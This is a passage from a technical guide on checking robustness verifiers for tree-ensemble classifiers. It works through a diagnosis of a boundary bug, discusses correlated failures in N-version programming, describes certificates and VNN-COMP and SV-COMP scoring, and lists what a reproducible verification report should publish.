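Setting ε above the exact distance revealed a more serious bug. One verifier mishandled properties that combine several conditions with "or", and reported robustness where counterexamples existed. The developers have since fixed the bug.

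The robustness labels for one type of network are less certain because they are based on a search from 50 random starting points, which could miss a counterexample.

Tree ensembles are easier to test because a computer can find the exact answer for a small model by checking every case. With three features and at most three thresholds per feature, there are at most 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 points to check, including those on thresholds. A script could generate thousands of such models and compare each tool's verdicts with the exact answers. It should deliberately place thresholds at the ends of the region and choose leaf values that produce ties, because random numbers rarely do either.

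### A complete diagnosis

In the two-tree model, tree 1 outputs −0.6 if x1 ≤ 99 and +0.3 otherwise, and tree 2 outputs +0.2 if x2 ≤ 50.5 and −0.1 otherwise. For the sample (100, 50) with ε = 1, tool A reports "not stable" and tool B reports "stable". The specification requires a closed region. B uses an open one, but the investigator does not yet know this.

1. **Compare the verdicts.** Both are definite, so this is a contradiction and not a timeout.
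2. **Replay the counterexample.** Tool A returns a box in which x1 is exactly 99 and x2 runs from 49 to 50.5. The point (99, 50) is in this box and in the agreed region. The library gives it a score of −0.4 and class 0, while the sample has a score of 0.5 and class 1. Tool B is therefore wrong about the agreed question.
3. **Shrink the model.** Without tree 1, both tools report "not stable" and the contradiction disappears. Without tree 2, it persists. Tree 1 is enough to reproduce it, and x2 no longer matters.
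4. **Check every cell.** At x1 = 99, the score is −0.6. Everywhere else in the region, it is +0.3. The tools can only disagree about the single value 99.
5. **Change the radius.** At ε = 0.75, both tools report "stable", and at ε = 1.25, both report "not stable". B's radius is therefore not on a completely different scale, and the problem lies at or near the limit.

The two main remaining explanations are that B excludes the limit from its region or that its converter changed x1 ≤ 99 to x1 < 99. Rounding is unlikely to be the cause with such small whole numbers.

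To decide between them, the investigator moves the threshold in tree 1 to 101, converts the model again and runs B at ε = 1:

| What B does | Threshold 99 | Threshold 101 |
|---|---|---|
| open region, correct split rule | stable | stable |
| closed region, converted to x1 < k | stable | not stable |

B reports "stable" at 101, which suggests that its region is open. An open region can hide a wrong split rule, so the investigator should also evaluate B's original converted model at (99, 50). A score of −0.4 shows that the model handles this split correctly.

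A solver with a guard value would produce the same row as an open region, so the investigator should check the documentation for one.

If B has no option for closed limits, a slightly larger radius such as 1.000001 gives the right verdict here. In other models, the investigator has to check for thresholds in the added margin. After the correction, the investigator also has to rerun all other cases where the tools contradict each other, because some may have a different cause.

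If the specification had required an open region, (99, 50) would lie outside it and A would be wrong. If it had not mentioned the limits, neither tool would be at fault.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| one verdict is missing | time or memory limit | run the sample alone with higher limits |
| contradictions only on misclassified samples | robustness in one tool, stability in the other | compare both with the model's original prediction |
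| contradictions disappear when ε changes slightly in either direction | region limits, split rule or rounding | one-tree models with thresholds at both ends of the region |
| one tool misses many confirmed counterexamples well inside the region | radius in the wrong units, or fixed features | a one-tree model for each feature, with the threshold halfway to the limit |
| contradictions go in opposite directions for the two classes | wrong constant or decision threshold | compare raw scores at the original samples |
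| contradictions go in both directions in a shallow forest | voting instead of averaging | compare predicted classes at radius 0 |
| counterexample lies outside the agreed region | larger radius, different limits or missing restrictions | check each feature's limits, then any joint restrictions |
| library gives two classes the same top score | tie rule | a one-leaf model with equal scores |
| counterexample fails only after saving | too few digits in the file | read the file back and compare the numbers |
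| verdict changes when the trees are reordered | rounding or a bug | shrink the case and add the leaf values exactly |
| whole region and its parts give different verdicts | gap between open parts, changed reference class or a bug | use overlapping parts and the original class |

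## What agreement between tools shows and what to publish

A second verifier can reveal many errors, but if both tools make the same mistake, their verdicts match and the comparison doesn't reveal it. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison of Silva and VoTE illustrates both points.

### Silva and VoTE

The Silva paper left the gap between the two tools' figures unexplained. In September 2020, Törnblom began a project at Linköping University to check the tools against each other. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models*, the project's public record, reports that the tools gave different robustness figures and that the comparison uncovered bugs in both tools. The record for the project's continuation until January 2021 repeats this abstract, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

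The record doesn't describe the bugs. The tools' commit histories may, as may Törnblom's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Efficient Formal Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensembles*, which is listed on Linköping University's page *John Törnblom*. Without a description, a reader cannot tell which older results the bugs affected, so it is safer to rerun Silva and VoTE results from before 2021 than to quote them.

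In their 2021 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani criticise the comparison in the Silva paper because it used different models and timeouts for the two tools. They gave both tools the same models and time limit, and fixed the version of each tool.

On six of the ten models tested, both tools decided every image and reported the same number of robust images. On the other four, timeouts prevented a direct comparison of the totals.

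Equal totals can hide contradictions that cancel out, but six equal totals make many such contradictions unlikely. Suppose each contradiction is equally likely to go in either direction. Two contradictions on one model then cancel out with probability 1/2, and two on each of the six models all cancel out with probability 1/64. With ten contradictions per model, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,500. Many bugs also push verdicts in only one direction, which would make the totals differ. The equal totals are therefore good evidence that neither tool had a frequent bug that the other lacked, at least on these models. They are much weaker evidence against rare bugs, because a single pair of opposite contradictions on one model would leave the totals equal. Comparing the verdicts image by image would reveal any contradictions.

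The developers presumably fixed the known bugs before the published comparison. If developers keep fixing bugs until two tools agree on a set of models, agreement on those models is guaranteed and is only weak evidence that the tools would agree on others. A better test would use new models chosen after the last fix.

Still, the project gives a strong reason to use a second tool, because people who used only Silva or only VoTE might never have noticed the bugs.

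### Independent programs can fail on the same inputs

N-version programming is meant to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among their programs' outputs. It works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

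Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. The two researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

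The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

In total, more than one program failed on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests.

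Some pairs of programs were much further from independence. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests, and one from Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325, more than a third of the Irvine program's failures.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases when precision is limited. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 0° at one of the points but forgot 180°. Tree verifiers can contain similar mistakes, such as rounding a threshold or mishandling a tie.

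Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not apply to other kinds of program. Their programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

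Shared errors are harder to notice in verifiers. Two programs that fail on the same radar input can still produce different wrong outputs, and comparing them will reveal the difference. A verifier has only two definite verdicts, so if both tools give the wrong one, they agree.

Suppose each of two verifiers gives a wrong verdict on one sample in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one sample in a million. If a third of one tool's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong on one sample in 3,000. In a test set of 10,000 samples, comparing the tools would then miss about three wrong verdicts.

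### What two verifiers may have in common

Separate development teams do not make two verification runs independent. The tools may still rely on the same components or on the same person's reading of the specification:

| Shared part | Possible shared error | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| converter or converted model | both tools analyse the wrong model | compare raw scores with the training library |
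| solver | both tools accept the same violation of a constraint | add a tool that does not use this solver |
| script that sets the region | both tools use the wrong radius | ask a second person to write the script from the specification |
| method for handling several classes | both tools misjudge targeted attacks | compare all classes at once |

The concern in the last row is realistic because Devos and colleagues describe the reduction to two classes as the usual approach in existing verifiers. Shared components also matter in neural network verification. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the two highest-placed tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use the Gurobi solver. They also shared the library in which SoundnessBench exposed an error.

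An investigator who can run only two tools should choose the two that have the least in common. Silva and VoTE both use abstract interpretation, with slightly different search strategies. VoTE and a mixed-integer method would be a more informative pair, because they search in different ways and would probably make different numerical errors. Each tool should start from the training library's own model file and use a separate converter.

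### Certificates that anyone can check

A verdict is more convincing if other people can check it without trusting the tool. They can check a "not stable" verdict using a counterexample. For a "stable" verdict, the tool can supply a certificate, such as a list of boxes that together cover the perturbation region, with a lower bound on the original class's lead in each box.

The verifier finds suitable boxes, which is the hard part. A much simpler program, the checker, then confirms that the boxes cover the region and that the lead is positive in every box.

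The earlier model with three trees and one feature, x, serves as an example. Tree A returns −0.3 for x ≤ 99 and +0.5 for x > 99. Tree B returns +0.5 for x ≤ 101 and −0.3 for x > 101. Tree C returns 0 for 96 < x ≤ 106 and −0.6 otherwise. The model predicts class 1 when the sum of the three outputs is positive.

For the sample x = 100 and a closed region with ε = 3, two boxes are enough:

| Box | Lowest value of A | Lowest value of B | Lowest value of C | Lower bound |
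|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 ≤ x ≤ 99 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 99 < x ≤ 103 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |

To check a bound, the program adds up each tree's lowest leaf value in the box, as VoTE does. Both sums are positive here, so the sample is stable. With more than two classes, the program repeats the calculation for each rival class.

The checker should recompute every bound from the training library's model file and ignore any numbers the verifier supplies, so that it can catch errors in the verifier's converter. Suppose the converter lost tree C's −0.6 leaves, and the verifier wrongly reported the sample as stable at ε = 5. If the first box in its certificate ran from 95 to 99, the checker would calculate −0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4 and reject the certificate.

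Checking that the boxes cover the region takes more care when there are many features. Adding up their volumes is not enough, because a missing edge has no volume. In the model with two trees and two features, all the counterexamples in the closed region with ε = 1 around (100, 50) lie on the edge where x1 = 99. If a false certificate left out only this edge, its boxes would still add up to the full area of the square.

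If the boxes overlap and come in no particular order, checking that they cover the region can be as hard as the original verification problem. Each clause of a logical formula rules out a box of assignments, and the formula has no solution exactly when these boxes cover every assignment.

The certificate can avoid this difficulty by recording how the verifier divided the region. The record starts with the whole region as one box. Each step either splits a box into the parts with x ≤ k and x > k, for some feature x and number k, or marks the box as finished. The two parts always cover the box they came from, including its edges, so the checker only has to confirm that every part is finished or split again. In the example, the whole certificate is a single split at 99.

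A certificate with N boxes contains N − 1 splits. If 10,000 samples need 1,000 boxes each and a split takes 12 bytes, the certificates for the whole test set take up about 120 MB. Some samples may need millions of boxes, and the full set of certificates could then be too large to publish. The investigator could instead choose 300 "stable" verdicts at random and produce certificates for those. If all 300 pass, the share of wrong "stable" verdicts is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

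VoTE could probably produce something similar with modest changes. A user could write a version of the property checker described on GitHub that saves every set of inputs it accepts. Someone would still have to write a program to check that the saved sets cover the region.

The certificate checker does so little arithmetic that it can add the leaf values as exact fractions. If the deployed program rounds, the checker should require a lead larger than that program's rounding error. The checker is also short enough for a second person to read in full, which is hardly practical for a complete verifier and its solver. But it takes the perturbation region from the specification, so it cannot detect a mistake there.

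### How competitions judge conflicting results

Software verification already has an established system for checking evidence. In SV-COMP, a competition for tools that check other programs for errors, participating tools produce files called witnesses to support their verdicts. Beyer and Strejček (2025), who chair the competition, give these scores:

| Verdict | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
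| the program has no error | +2 | −32 |
| the program has an error | +1 | −16 |
| unknown | 0 | 0 |

SV-COMP penalises a missed error twice as heavily as a false alarm. It also has a track for programs that check witnesses. The organisers use voting to decide which witnesses are valid, because checking thousands by hand would take too long, so even these reference answers depend partly on agreement between programs.

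VNN-COMP requires tools to supply a counterexample for any violation they report. Its 2025 report explains that the correct answer is generally not known in advance, so if two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample is valid.

This rule settles disagreements but does not detect shared errors. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, none of them provides a counterexample, and all of them can earn 10 points. The organisers can notice such an error only in cases with a known answer, such as those from SoundnessBench.

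Penalties do not fully prevent guessing either. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score if the guess is correct more than 93.75% of the time. The threshold in SV-COMP is about 94.1% for both kinds of verdict. SobolBox, which came last of the seven tools in VNN-COMP 2025, looks for violations by sampling inputs. If it finds none, it can report that the property holds, a verdict that its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

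The organisers of a competition for tree verifiers would need to choose samples carefully for the same reason. If 95% of the samples were stable, a program that reported every sample as stable would earn 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2 points per sample on average. The organisers could prevent this by including more unstable samples or raising the penalty.

Whether a counterexample is valid can depend on the hardware. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore prepared two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The 2025 report mentions an alternative scoring scheme, probably the one with the tolerance, under which the fifth- and sixth-ranked tools switch places.

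VNN-COMP covers neural networks, according to its homepage, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, and all 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 used them. Much of the procedure would also suit tree ensembles. The ONNX model format can represent trees, and the VNN-LIB specification format can express limits on each feature and comparisons between class scores.

Some of the rules are worth copying even when comparing only two tools. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers run every tool themselves on standard hardware, using settings from the tools' authors. In 2025, participants had to choose these settings before they saw the final test cases, which stopped them from tuning a tool to a particular sample. The organisers also measured how long each tool took to start and adjusted the time limits so that slow startup did not cause extra timeouts.

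### What to publish

The VNN-COMP 2025 report is a good model for describing an experiment. It links to the benchmarks and results, lists the hardware and external licences for each tool, and gives the exact commit (a saved state of the source code with its own identifier) for most tools. The α,β-CROWN team also keeps a separate copy of its program solely for reproducing its competition results.

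A tool's name is not enough to identify the program. In the copy of Silva's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the instructions are to download the current source code, with no version specified. The copy also lists October 2023 as the repository's last update, more than two years after the comparison with VoTE. Someone who follows the instructions may run a different program from the one in the 2021 paper.

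To make a verification result reproducible, the investigator should publish:

- the model file from the training library, every converted version and the converter itself, with a hash of each file
- the full specification and the numbered test samples, with the script that passes them to each tool
- the commit, build settings and complete command for each tool, and the version of any solver it uses
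- the processor, the memory, the number of samples running in parallel, and the time and memory limits for each sample
- the predicted class, verdict and running time for each sample and tool, with the reason for every unknown verdict
- every counterexample, with enough digits to recover the exact numbers, and the library's scores at that point
- certificates for the "stable" verdicts, if a tool can produce them

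A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the first Silva and VoTE papers had included hashes, readers could have seen immediately that the 17.8% and 14.2% figures belonged to different forests. Files with different hashes can still contain the same model, because an extra space in a JSON file changes its hash without affecting any prediction, so readers also need the files themselves.

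The results for individual samples take up little space. The table shows four rows from an imaginary file:

| Sample | Correct label | Predicted class | Tool | Verdict | Seconds | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 7 | A | not stable | 0.4 | counterexample 17-A |
| 17 | 7 | 7 | B | unknown | 60.0 | time limit |
| 18 | 2 | 6 | A | stable | 0.1 | |
| 18 | 2 | 6 | B | stable | 0.2 | |

A reader can see that the tools don't contradict each other on sample 17 and can replay the counterexample to confirm that the sample is unstable. Sample 18 is stable but not robust. With 10,000 samples and two tools, such a file has 20,000 rows and usually takes up a megabyte or two. Anyone can use it to calculate all five metrics, the interval that allows for unknown verdicts, and the number of contradictions.

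Some of this material may be too sensitive to publish. A counterexample differs from the original sample by at most ε in each feature, so if the sample is a patient's medical record, the counterexample reveals almost all of it. For a malware detector, a list of counterexamples could show attackers how to avoid detection. The investigator can instead publish the hashes and totals and give the files to an auditor, who can use the hashes to confirm that these are the files behind the published result.
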